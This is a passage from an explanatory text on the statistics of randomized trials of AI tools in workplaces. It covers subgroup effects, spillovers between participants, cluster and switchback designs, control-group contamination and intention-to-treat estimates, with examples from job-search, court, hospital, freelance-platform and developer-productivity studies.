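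To limit such problems, researchers name a few subgroups before they see the results and say which way they expect the difference to go. When nobody knows in advance which groups matter, they can use a causal forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data. Each tree repeatedly splits the caseworkers in two, for instance at three years' experience, wherever the estimated effect differs most between the two sides. Splits chosen this way tend to exaggerate the difference, so researchers usually choose the splits with one half of the data and estimate the effects with the other. Averaging over all the trees gives a predicted effect for any combination of characteristics.

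A causal forest can find combinations of characteristics that nobody had thought to test, such as new recruits in offices with many disputed claims. But detecting differences in effects still takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect, and 1,000 caseworkers are few for this purpose. The agency could check the forest by fitting it to half of its offices and testing in the other half whether the caseworkers with the highest predicted gains gained more than the others.

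### Education, grades and skill with AI

The call-centre study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found the largest gains among novices, and several later experiments examined whether AI narrows gaps more generally. This is hard to test inside one company, because hiring has already selected people of similar education. For *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 with varied schooling. The participants did an online business problem-solving task for pay that depended on their performance, and the researchers randomly gave some of them an AI assistant.

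Without AI, people with more education outperformed those with less by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, both groups did better and the gap fell to 0.139. The interaction is the difference between these two gaps, 0.409 standard deviations. Its standard error would be about 0.12 if the four groups defined by education and AI access were equally large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Cruces and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to make this comparison, which makes the result more credible.

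The result concerns a single general task, not a job. The education gap was still there when participants later did an exercise without AI, so the assistant had narrowed the difference in people's output more than the difference in their skills. One plausible reason is that the assistant did much of the work for everybody. The gap might shrink less in a specialized job, where workers must recognize a bad answer.

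Anand and Idan found a different pattern in a much smaller trial, reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026). They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. They randomly assigned the students to two groups, one allowed to use only the free version of ChatGPT and the other allowed to use anything except language models. In the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 0.56 out of 1 and the other group averaged 0.48.

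The effect varied significantly with students' ability to write good prompts and check the answers, which Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence (p < 0.05). It did not vary significantly with grades (p = 0.59) or prior knowledge (p = 0.2). Students who had this competence gained most, and those with little of it gained little or even lost. Anand and Idan conclude that AI evens out the old academic inequalities but creates a new one based on this competence.

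The first half of that conclusion is not well supported. Even if all 179 students had taken the final exam and the groups had been equal, the difference in effect between students with high and low grades would have had a standard error of about 0.07. The smallest difference the trial could reliably detect would then be about 0.2, two and a half times the average effect. The non-significant interaction is therefore compatible with AI helping the best students much more or much less than the others.

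The finding about interaction competence has other weaknesses. Anand and Idan write in one place that students rated their own competence before the trial, and elsewhere that they inferred it from behaviour. If they meant behaviour during the trial, it is not a characteristic the students had beforehand, and randomization no longer protects the comparison. Also, 20 students dropped out of the group without language models and only 9 dropped out of the ChatGPT group, so the students who remained may not have been comparable.

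Anand and Idan also tried to help novices in the ChatGPT group. Novices given a map of the topics to study scored 0.45, against 0.38 for those without one, and the map seemed to help most where interaction competence was low. Neither result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The map is promising enough to test in a larger trial, since an employer can hand out a study guide more easily than it can replace its staff.

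Researchers can't randomize people's education or skill, so the two experiments can show that AI helped less-educated participants more, but not that their education was the reason. Those participants may also have been younger or less used to office work. Differences in uptake can create a similar ambiguity. In the three GitHub Copilot trials, being offered the tool raised output more among junior developers, either because it helped them more or because more of them used it.

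### When an average hides a reversal

Suppose that half of the agency's caseworkers are novices, who each gain five claims a week from the assistant, and half are experienced and each lose one because they spend time checking drafts they didn't need. The average effect is a gain of two claims a week. In an agency where nine in ten caseworkers are experienced, the same assistant would have an average effect of 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4. Each average is correct for its own agency, but a manager at the second agency who relied on the first agency's trial would buy a tool that reduces output.

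The agency would also do better to give the assistant only to novices than to rely on the average effect and give it to everyone. Output would rise by 2.5 claims per caseworker across the whole staff instead of 2, with half as many licences.

A trial may be large enough to show that effects differ between groups but too small to show that one group is worse off. With 1,000 caseworkers, the six-claim difference between the effects on novices and experienced staff is almost five standard errors, so the agency would almost certainly detect it. But the estimated effect on experienced staff has a standard error of 0.9 claims, so a true loss of one claim would often look like no effect or a small gain. To detect that loss reliably, the agency would need about 3,140 experienced caseworkers.

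The assistant can also raise output on average but lower it in some offices. If the average effect is 2 and the standard deviation between offices is 3, the assistant would lower output in about a quarter of them. If the agency reports this spread beside the average, managers will know that a disappointing result in their own office may be real and worth investigating.

### Why subgroup findings often fail to repeat

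As with checks for imbalance between groups, false positives accumulate when an analyst tests many interactions. Testing 20 unrelated characteristics at the 5 per cent significance level gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive. The analyst can also choose where to divide the groups. If dividing people at two years' experience shows no difference in effect, dividing them at three or five years might. A reader who sees only the significant result can't tell how many other tests the analyst ran.

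A real difference can also fail to appear in a second trial. The agency's simplest trial of 1,000 caseworkers estimates the one-claim difference in effect between novices and experienced staff with a standard error of 1.26. It therefore has only about a 12 per cent chance of a significant result, and a significant estimate would greatly exaggerate the difference. A second agency that repeated the trial at the same size would have the same chance, so it would probably report that the first finding had failed to replicate, even though the difference is real.

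Some disagreements arise because researchers measure gains on different scales. If the assistant raises novices from 30 claims to 33 and experienced staff from 50 to 54, experienced staff gain more claims, but novices gain more in percentage terms, 10 per cent against 8. With the same data, one research team could report that AI narrows the gap between the two groups and another that AI widens it.

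The difference between groups may also vary from site to site. Novices might gain more than their colleagues in an office where nobody has time to train them, but no more than anyone else in an office with good mentors. Fisher's reasoning about farms applies to this difference too. To predict whether novices will gain more elsewhere, the agency has to see how consistently they gained more across its own offices.

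## Spillovers between participants

So far, the agency's calculations have assumed that a caseworker's output depends on whether she has the assistant, whoever else has it. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. Let z be the full list of who has the assistant, with zᵢ = 1 if caseworker i has it and 0 if not. In principle, every possible list could give her a different result, Yᵢ(z), so in an agency of 1,000 she would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ potential outcomes instead of two. The assumption is that only her own entry in the list matters:

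Yᵢ(z) = Yᵢ(zᵢ).

On a farm, the assumption that treating one plot doesn't affect another fails when rain washes fertilizer into the next plot or a tall variety shades a short one. People can affect each other in many more ways. Caseworkers with an AI assistant may share tips with colleagues who don't have it. A judge who sees a computer's risk score in some cases may start to decide the other cases differently. Applicants who write their letters with AI compete for the same jobs as applicants who don't.

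### Bias in either direction

Suppose the agency gives the assistant to half the caseworkers in each office. Those who have it go from 40 claims a week to 43, and their colleagues without it go from 40 to 41 because they pick up tips. The trial estimates an effect of two claims, but a full rollout would add at least three, as long as one caseworker's use of the assistant doesn't reduce another's output. It would add four if tips help caseworkers who have the assistant as much as those who don't, and if that help grows in proportion to the number of colleagues who have it. Each caseworker would then gain two claims from her own assistant and two from her colleagues' tips, up from one when only half of them had it.

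Competition between participants can bias the estimate upward. In a hypothetical trial, 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and half of them are given an AI tool that improves their applications. Sixty of the 100 people with the tool get a job, compared with 40 of the 100 without it, so the estimated effect is a 20 percentage point increase in the chance of finding work. If all 200 had the tool, 100 would still get jobs, the same number as if nobody had it, so the effect would be zero.

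The agency could have this problem too if its caseworkers take claims from a shared queue. Those with the assistant might finish early and take the easy claims, leaving the difficult ones to the control group. An ordinary trial can't show whether the bias overstates or understates the assistant's effect, because it measures only the difference between the two groups.

### Guard rows

Farm experimenters discard the border rows of each plot, called guard rows, because these rows get shade and stray fertilizer from the next plot. In a plot six rows wide, discarding one row on each side excludes a third of the crop.

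The human counterpart of a guard row is a group of people whose results the experimenter ignores. The agency could give the assistant to one team, leave out the results of the team at the next desks, and use a team on another floor as the control group. Online platforms have a more formal version called the independent-set design, which randomizes only among users who have no connection with each other. This often means discarding many users, as Min, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, a study from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou.

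Crop trials often separate plots with guard rows, which are left out of the analysis. Buffers like these work less well with people. A plant shades only its near neighbors, but someone in a team left out of the analysis can still pass a good prompt on to the control group.

### Randomizing whole offices

If caseworkers share tips only within their own office, the agency can randomly choose 20 of the 40 offices and give the assistant to everyone in them. No untreated caseworker then shares an office with a treated one. Comparing the two groups of offices estimates the effect of giving the assistant to a whole office, including anything colleagues learn from each other, which is usually what a manager wants to know.

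The disadvantage is a loss of precision. Colleagues' results resemble each other, so 25 caseworkers in one office provide less information than 25 from all over the agency. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between offices. Here it is 5/100, or 0.05. The mean of an office with 25 caseworkers has a variance of 5 + 95/25 = 8.8. If the 25 were unrelated, the variance would be 100/25 = 4. The ratio of the two is the design effect, and for clusters of m people it is

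1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2.

The agency's 1,000 caseworkers therefore give the trial only as much precision as about 455 independently randomized ones would. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.2, from 0.63 to 0.94 claims, and the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect rises from 1.8 to 2.6 claims.

Even a small correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large, and a large correlation can ruin a trial. In the claimant satisfaction example, where 60 of the 100 units of variance lay between offices, the design effect would be 15.4. Hiring more caseworkers in the same 40 offices would not help much, because the standard error for the number of claims could not fall below 0.71 however many people worked in each office. Adding offices helps more, and so does adjusting for each office's past output.

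Randomizing offices is worth the loss of precision only if the spillover is large enough. If a full rollout would add exactly three claims, the trial that randomizes individuals is off by one claim on average and also has a standard error of 0.63. Its typical distance from the truth is √(1² + 0.63²), or about 1.2 claims, compared with 0.94 for the trial that randomizes offices. If the bias were smaller than about 0.7 claims, randomizing individuals would usually get closer to the truth. Larger trials favor randomizing offices, because a larger sample reduces the standard error but not the bias.

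### Randomizing the share treated

An agency that wants to measure the spillover itself can randomize in two stages. It first draws lots to decide what share of each office will get the assistant, for example none, half or all. In the offices where the share is half, it then draws lots among the caseworkers. If tips spread in proportion to the number of people with the assistant, the average results would be:

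| Share of the office with the assistant | Caseworkers without it | Caseworkers with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | |
| Half | 41 | 43 |
| All | | 44 |

The middle row shows the ordinary trial, whose estimate is two claims. The spillovers are the changes down each column, one claim for people without the assistant and one for people with it. The effect of a full rollout is four claims, the difference between the top and bottom rows.

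This design needs many offices. If the agency assigned 14 offices to the top row and 13 to each of the others, the estimated spillover on untreated caseworkers would have a standard error of about 1.3 claims. The trial could reliably detect only a spillover of about 3.5 claims or more, which is much larger than the real one.

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a national trial on the website of Denmark's public employment service, which benefit recipients have to visit at least once a week. The trial varied what 92,098 unemployed people saw there. One group saw occupations recommended by an algorithm, based on the jobs that people with similar backgrounds had recently moved into. A second group saw how many vacancies there were in the occupations they had already chosen, and a third saw both. The control group saw general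 information about the website.

The researchers first randomly assigned Denmark's 98 municipalities to three groups. In ten municipalities nobody got the advice, in 44 each job seeker had a 60 per cent chance of getting it, and in the other 44 the chance was 90 per cent. Because people look for work across municipal borders, the analysis used the share of job seekers treated in each municipality and its neighbours combined.

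The advice seemed to do little in a simple comparison of treated and untreated people across the whole country. After a year, the vacancy figures had raised earnings by 1.9 per cent, and neither of the other versions had a significant effect. Altmann and colleagues explain that such a comparison mixes the direct effect of the advice with the difference between the spillovers on the two groups. The recommendations and the vacancy figures each raised working hours and earnings by 8.5 to 9.5 per cent where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, but treated people did no better than the control group where more than three quarters got it.

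The losers here were other treated people, unlike in the example with 100 jobs. Job seekers with similar profiles got similar advice, so they applied for the same vacancies. Untreated people did not lose and may have gained slightly, perhaps because they faced less competition for jobs the advice did not favour.

The regression results make it possible to compare a pilot with a full rollout. Let T be the share of job seekers in the area who get advice. Compared with an untreated person in an area where nobody gets any, someone who gets the recommendations earns an extra

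18,412 − 18,283 × T

When T, the share of job seekers treated, is close to 0, as in a small pilot, the gain over the year is about 12.6 per cent of average earnings. When T is 1, the gain is about 130 Danish kroner, or practically nothing. A pilot covering a few per cent of job seekers would therefore have been a very misleading guide to national policy.

The estimate for a full rollout extends a straight line slightly beyond the data, as the highest share in any area was 91 per cent. The estimate of large gains at low shares also depends on a narrow group of treated people. Treated people lived only in municipalities that assigned advice to 60 or 90 per cent, so those in areas where the share was below half must nearly all have lived next to one of the ten municipalities without advice. IZA World of Labor's *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, a shorter account by the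 researchers, puts the gain at low shares at more than 5 per cent and draws the same conclusion about scale.

In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), occupational recommendations raised applications to posted vacancies by 11 per cent among job seekers with accurate or favourable beliefs, but did not measurably improve their re-employment. Competition between applicants could explain this, but so could recommendations for jobs that didn't suit them. Pessimistic job seekers largely ignored the suggested occupations, yet the recommendations improved their chances of finding work.

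### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

Spillovers can also pass through a professional who serves both treated and control participants. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such spillovers at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. They first randomly split 179 physicians into 117 whose patients might get access to a medical chatbot and 62 whose patients would not. Patients who booked online with one of the 117 then had a 50% chance of receiving a link to the chatbot, on average about a day before their visit. The analysis covers 11,666 completed visits to the 117 physicians and 6,010 to the other 62.

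When patients had the link to the chatbot, they used it before only 17 per cent of visits. The chatbot usually added warnings when it mentioned medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the times it mentioned them. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of legal liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary test probably wouldn't.

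The physicians' decisions changed in the same direction. Among patients of the same physician, access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from an average of 87 per cent, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from an average of 23 per cent. Total spending did not change detectably. These are intention-to-treat effects, averaged over everyone who got the link. If the link affected only the people who used it, the effects on users were about six times as large: a 27-point drop in the share of visits with a prescription and a 16-point rise in the share with a test.

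Both changes occurred mainly among physicians who said they were open to patients' own medical knowledge, which is consistent with patients having brought the chatbot's advice into the consultation. The trial can't show whether patients were better off. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others useful. Slightly fewer treated patients returned within two weeks, but that result was only marginally significant.

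To test for spillovers, the researchers compared patients without chatbot access who saw one of the 117 physicians with patients of the other 62. If physicians had changed their habits after meeting patients who had consulted the chatbot, these two groups of patients should have differed. They did not differ significantly in prescriptions, tests or return visits. The two groups of physicians also showed no lasting difference after the trial ended.

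However, the physicians met few chatbot users. Users made 998 visits to 117 physicians, so each physician saw an average of eight or nine in a month. That is about one in 12 of the patients who booked online with them, and a smaller share of all their patients, because about a third of the hospital's outpatients came without an online booking. The researchers did not tell the physicians about the trial, although most users who answered a survey said they had mentioned the chatbot during the visit. Eight or nine such conversations are unlikely to have changed how a physician treated other patients. If 60 per cent of patients consulted a chatbot first, physicians would meet about seven times as many users.

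The test was probably not very precise either. If differences between physicians accounted for a tenth of the variation in prescribing, a simple comparison of the two groups could reliably detect only differences of about five percentage points or more, which is larger than the effect of access on the treated patients themselves. Chen and colleagues improved on this by comparing physicians with their own earlier records, but they might still have missed a spillover of one or two points.

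They acknowledge in their introduction that the null result applies to the exposure in their trial, but then conclude more firmly that patients who consult AI do not affect other patients. This matters for policy because they also argue that unequal access to chatbots may lead directly to unequal benefits. Younger, male and employed patients were more likely to use the chatbot. If physicians did change their habits once many patients used one, patients who never used a chatbot would be affected too, for better or worse.

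### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

The trial that assigned cases by odd and even case numbers ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether the person can go home on a signed promise to return to court or must first deposit money as bail. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores for the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, along with a recommended decision. In odd-numbered cases, the judge decided without it.

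*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found little overall effect on the judge's decisions in an early analysis of 1,891 cases. The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), show a modest shift towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45 per cent were released on a signed promise when the judge had the score, compared with 58 per cent when the judge did not. Rates of new crime, missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly.

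Imai and colleagues assumed that showing the score in one case did not affect the decision in another. They left out people's later arrests, which removes one obvious link between cases. They also tested whether decisions on one hearing day depended on how many cases had carried a score on the previous hearing day, and found no sign that they did (p = 0.71). They advise caution because the test had 80 per cent power only if showing scores in every case on one day, rather than in none, multiplied the odds of a harsher decision on the next hearing day by about 2.7.

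Raji and Liu (2025) make a more basic objection in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They argue that a judge's willingness to follow a score depends on how many of her cases have one. Judges like to be consistent, so a judge who has scores in only half of her cases may largely ignore them, whereas one who always has them may learn to rely on them. But a judge who sees high-risk warnings all day may run out of capacity to respond, or may lose trust after seeing the algorithm make mistakes.

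Their model makes this precise. When the algorithm and the judge disagree, she follows it with some probability J, which changes with her experience. Take an algorithm that recommends detention in 25 more cases per hundred than she would choose herself. In the consistency version, let J be 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of her cases that carry a score. In the capacity version, let J be 0.5 minus 0.4 times the share of her cases in which she sees a high-risk warning, and let half of all scores be high-risk. The score then raises detentions per hundred cases by J × 25:

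| How the judge reacts | Scores in half of her cases | Scores in all of her cases |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on scores more as she gets used to them | 10 | 15 |
| Responds less as warnings accumulate | 10 | 7.5 |

A trial that shows scores in half the cases would give the same result for both judges, but that result would underestimate the effect of full adoption for one judge and overestimate it for the other.

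The test in Dane County could not have detected this. In the model, the judge reacts to the long-run share of cases with a score. After a few hundred cases, that share stays very close to one half, even after an unusual day. The test compared the real sequence of cases with reshuffled ones, in which the long-run share was also about one half. No analysis of such a trial can show how the judge would behave if every case had a score, because that never happened in the trial.

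Raji and Liu therefore recommend randomizing judges as well as cases, so that some judges always get the scores and others never do. Chen and colleagues' hospital trial also randomized at both levels, but all of its physicians had low exposure. The main obstacle in courts is the small number of judges. If each judge decides 500 cases and only 2 per cent of the variance lies between judges, the design effect is about 11. According to *Triage Score* (2026), another trial of the same assessment, in four Utah counties, randomized defendants and kept each in the same condition for any later arrests. A judge in such a trial can still see scores for some defendants and not for others.

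The objection rests on an assumption about how judges behave. Raji and Liu support the objection with psychology research and with simulations based on the Dane County data. In the simulations, different levels of exposure changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women and very little for white men. These results show how much the design could matter if judges behave as the model assumes, but they are not evidence that judges behave that way.

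Even if full exposure would have changed more decisions in Dane County, it might not have reduced crime. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail decisions could have changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of the people arrested.

### Changes to a whole market

Some spillovers reach everyone in a market, leaving no unaffected control group within it. In April 2023 the online labour platform Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote cover letters for workers on its more expensive membership plans. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than 5 million applications from before and after the launch. Using difference-in-differences, it estimated that access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2 per cent, though this estimate was not robust. The total number of people hired did not change detectably, so any extra jobs won by workers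 with the tool may have been lost by other workers.

The tool also appears to have changed how employers read letters. Before the launch, closely tailoring a letter to the job made a reply more likely. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and replies fell by 52 per cent, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers could not tell which letters came from the AI, so they paid less attention to all of them and more to workers' reputation scores. Workers who still tailored every letter by hand benefited less from doing so because other workers were using the tool.

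A comparison between workers with and without access can't measure this change, since it affected both groups. The researchers had to compare the market before and after the launch, which is weaker evidence. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks before the tool appeared, so workers using GPT-4 instead may have caused part of the decline.

Counting total hires may also miss changes in who gets hired. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses a statistical model of hiring on the same platform to estimate what would happen if cover letters no longer carried any information about the applicant. The share of job posts that led to a hire would fall only slightly, from 40.9 to 40.2 per cent. But employers would hire fewer high-ability workers and more low-ability ones, because they could no longer tell them apart as easily.

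A platform can test such effects with a switchback design, which switches the whole market between treatment and control over time. Each morning, for example, it could toss a coin to decide whether all workers or none have the letter-writing tool that day. Applicants who compete on the same day then work under the same conditions. The experimental unit is the day, so a 60-day trial has 60 units even if 10,000 people apply for jobs each day.

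Switchback designs, like crossover trials, are vulnerable to carryover. Min and colleagues note that they work less well when interactions between users extend over time. A job posted on Monday may still attract applications on Thursday, when the tool is off. The platform could use three-day periods and ignore the first day of each. A 60-day trial would then yield 40 days of data, but only 20 independent periods. It still wouldn't capture employers' loss of faith in cover letters, which is unlikely to appear and disappear every three days.

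For slow changes like this, the platform needs separate markets that stay in one condition for months. Delivery and taxi companies can assign whole cities. A freelance platform, where people work for clients all over the world, might assign whole categories of work, such as web programming or translation, if few workers and employers use more than one category. Either way, there are few units and the design effect is large.

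### Clusters drawn from a social network

When people influence each other mainly through personal contacts, experimenters can build clusters from a map of those contacts. At Kuaishou, Min and colleagues did this for tests of features that encourage users to share videos:

1. They linked users who follow, message, like, comment on or share with each other, and gave stronger links more weight.
2. An algorithm called Louvain grouped users so that as many of these links as possible fell within groups. The researchers added a penalty for large groups, because one enormous cluster would unbalance the trial.
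3. If a group was still too large, they moved its least connected members into a new one.
4. They then randomized whole clusters, and used predictions from users' earlier behaviour to recover some of the lost precision, much as the benefits agency would use last quarter's output.

They report that this reduced spillovers substantially in a test of a sharing feature, compared with randomizing individual users.

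Some contacts will always cross cluster boundaries. If 80 per cent of a person's contacts are in her own cluster and half of all clusters get the treatment, then on average 90 per cent of a treated person's contacts are treated, compared with 10 per cent of a control person's. With individual randomization, the figure would be 50 per cent for both. In the benefits agency, where a caseworker gains two claims from her own assistant and up to two from her colleagues, a trial with such clusters would estimate an effect of 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 claims, much closer to the true effect of four than the ordinary trial's estimate of two.

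The agency could draw a similar map from records of who emails whom, but it would miss tips that people exchange over lunch, and contacts change when staff move between teams. The assistant might also change who talks to whom, if caseworkers start asking it questions they used to ask colleagues. The agency should therefore fix the clusters before the trial begins, and can check afterwards how many contacts occurred between people in different clusters.

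## Control groups who use AI anyway, or refuse to go without it

Even if treated caseworkers never share a tip, the control group can get AI elsewhere. A caseworker who lacks the agency's assistant can open a free chatbot on her phone, and her search engine or word processor may already include AI features. Statisticians call it contamination when members of the control group obtain the treatment or something like it. Farm trials rarely have this problem, because people seldom fertilize the control plots by accident.

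One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also compared AI trials with drug trials. Patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but those in the control group of an AI trial can easily cheat, especially if they're allowed to use the internet.

The interviewees also described very different control conditions. Some trials allowed only web search or tools without AI, while others gave the control group human experts or other software. The choice changes what the trial measures. Programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so a trial that leaves autocomplete in place measures what the assistant adds to it. The interviewees wanted researchers to name the technology the AI displaces and to agree on standard sets of control tools for common settings.

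An employer can most easily keep a control group while a tool is new and the employer decides who gets it. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) is a registered study of a large technology firm that randomly gave some of its sales and support staff AI tools, including one that listens to calls and suggests what to say. The control group worked without the tools for several quarters in 2024 and 2025, until the firm gave them to everyone. An employer can withhold its own software, but it has much less control over what employees use on their own phones.

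### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

A lottery can decide who gets an offer of AI, but people decide for themselves whether to use it. Let Z = 1 for caseworkers whom the agency offers the assistant and Z = 0 for the rest. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of the offer, whether or not people take it up:

ITT = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0].

Random assignment keeps this comparison unbiased no matter how many people ignore the assistant or find another one. The result is often what a manager needs to know, since the agency can offer software but can't make people use it. However, it averages users and non-users together, so it doesn't show how much the assistant helps the people who use it.

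To estimate that, sort the caseworkers by what they would do with and without the offer:

| Type | With the offer | Without the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | Use AI | Use AI |
| Compliers | Use AI | Don't use AI |
| Never-takers | Don't use AI | Don't use AI |
| Defiers | Don't use AI | Use AI |

Suppose there are no defiers, and the offer affects results only by changing who uses AI. Then it makes no difference to always-takers or never-takers, who behave the same either way. The whole intention-to-treat effect comes from the compliers:

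ITT = (share of compliers) × (average effect on compliers).

In the group with the offer, always-takers and compliers use AI. In the other group, only always-takers do. The difference in take-up between the groups is therefore the share of compliers, which gives

effect on compliers = ITT ÷ (take-up with the offer − take-up without it).

In the Sichuan hospital trial, the chatbot link lowered prescriptions by 4.6 percentage points, and the chatbot was used in 17 per cent of visits. The effect on compliers is therefore 4.6 ÷ 0.17, the 27 points given earlier. Dividing by 0.17 also makes the standard error about six times as large, so the larger estimate is no more certain.

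The calculation depends on five assumptions:

- Chance decides who gets the offer.
- The offer changes results only through use, which economists call the exclusion restriction. If merely receiving the link led patients to prepare better questions, and this accounted for one of the 4.6 points, the effect of using the chatbot would be 3.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 21 points.
- There are no defiers. This is usually plausible, although an employee might drop a tool because her manager starts promoting it.
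- The offer raises take-up. If it barely does, the division magnifies any small bias enormously.
- One person's offer doesn't affect another person's result.

"Use" must also mean the same thing in both groups. The 27 points are the effect of using the hospital's chatbot compared with whatever those patients would otherwise have done. Some of them might have asked a different chatbot. Suppose 5 of every 17 users would have done so, and that it would have influenced their visit in the same way. The offer would then have raised the use of any chatbot by only 12 points, and the effect of consulting a chatbot would be 4.6 ÷ 0.12, or about 38 points.

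Contamination would make the benefits agency's estimate much less precise. If 80 per cent of the treatment group use the assistant, 30 per cent of the control group use an equally good chatbot, and AI adds two claims a week for anybody who uses it, the difference in take-up is 0.5 and the intention-to-treat effect is 0.5 × 2, or one claim a week. Dividing by 0.5 recovers the two claims, but detecting an effect of one claim takes about 3,140 caseworkers, compared with 785 for an effect of two. The required sample grows with one over the square of the difference in take-up, so if 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other used AI, the agency would need about 78,000 caseworkers.

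Even a sample that large would measure the effect only on the one caseworker in ten who uses AI if the agency supplies it and not otherwise. The trial can't measure AI's effect on the enthusiasts, because they are always-takers, who use it whether or not the agency supplies it.

The division can also mislead when the control group's tools are worse than the assistant. Suppose 30 per cent of the control group use chatbots that add one claim per user, and all of these people would switch to the assistant if they had it. The treatment group gains 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 claims on average and the control group 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the intention-to-treat effect is 1.3. Dividing by the difference in take-up, 0.5, gives 2.6 claims, more than the 2 that the assistant adds for each user. The estimate is too high because the offer also improved the always-takers' results by giving them a better tool, which violates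 the exclusion restriction.

Preventing contamination is better than correcting for it. The practitioners suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites on the network, and keeping the two groups on separate schedules. They also proposed letting participants admit to cheating after the trial without losing their pay. Rewards for good performance make a trial more realistic, but they give the control group a reason to cheat.

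Another of their suggestions, removing people who broke the rules, is risky. The 30 per cent of a control group who secretly use chatbots may also be its keenest workers. If they would average 44 claims without AI, and the whole group would average 40, the rest would average about 38.3. Removing the chatbot users would then overstate the assistant's effect by about 1.7 claims. It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group, record who used what, and report the intention-to-treat effect first.

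### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR kept the control condition unusually free of AI in its trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them 150 dollars an hour. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average.

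Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it was forbidden, they could use search engines but no generative AI, not even autocomplete based on a language model. Screen recordings let the researchers check whether developers followed the rules. Because developers didn't have to use AI when it was allowed, the trial estimated an intention-to-treat effect.

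The outcome was the percentage change in the time a task took:

S = E[time with AI allowed] ÷ E[time without AI] − 1.

Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, developers took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

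The developers' own records of how long they spent on each task contradicted their general impression. This is a good reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

The slowdown doesn't generalize far. The developers knew their code extremely well and worked on projects that averaged 1.1 million lines and had strict standards for new contributions. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, several of them specific to this setting. The models used are also long out of date.

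### Participants who know they have AI

In a drug trial, the control group can take a pill that looks like the real one, so patients don't know which group they are in. The practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that this kind of blinding is often infeasible in AI trials, because participants can see whether they are talking to a chatbot. Part of the measured effect may then come from what people expect of AI (an expectancy effect). A caseworker who is excited about her new assistant may work harder for a few weeks, and a colleague in the control group may resent not having one.

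Researchers can at least hide who was in which group from the people who grade the work or analyse the data. Participants' expectations about the assistant are part of the effect an employer wants to measure, because the employer's staff will have expectations too, but they are a source of error for anyone who wants to know how capable the model is.

The direction of any bias from expectations also matters. METR's developers expected AI to save time, which should have made them work faster with it, or at least record shorter times. Their expectations therefore can't easily explain why they were slower with AI, unless they also made a special effort on the tasks without it.

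### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It followed 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data did not reliably show how AI was affecting productivity.

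| Developers | Tools from | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 newly recruited | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither later estimate is distinguishable from no effect. The shift from +19 to −18 per cent is a little over two standard errors if the estimates are independent, which is some evidence that the tools had become more useful. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may differ from those who didn't.

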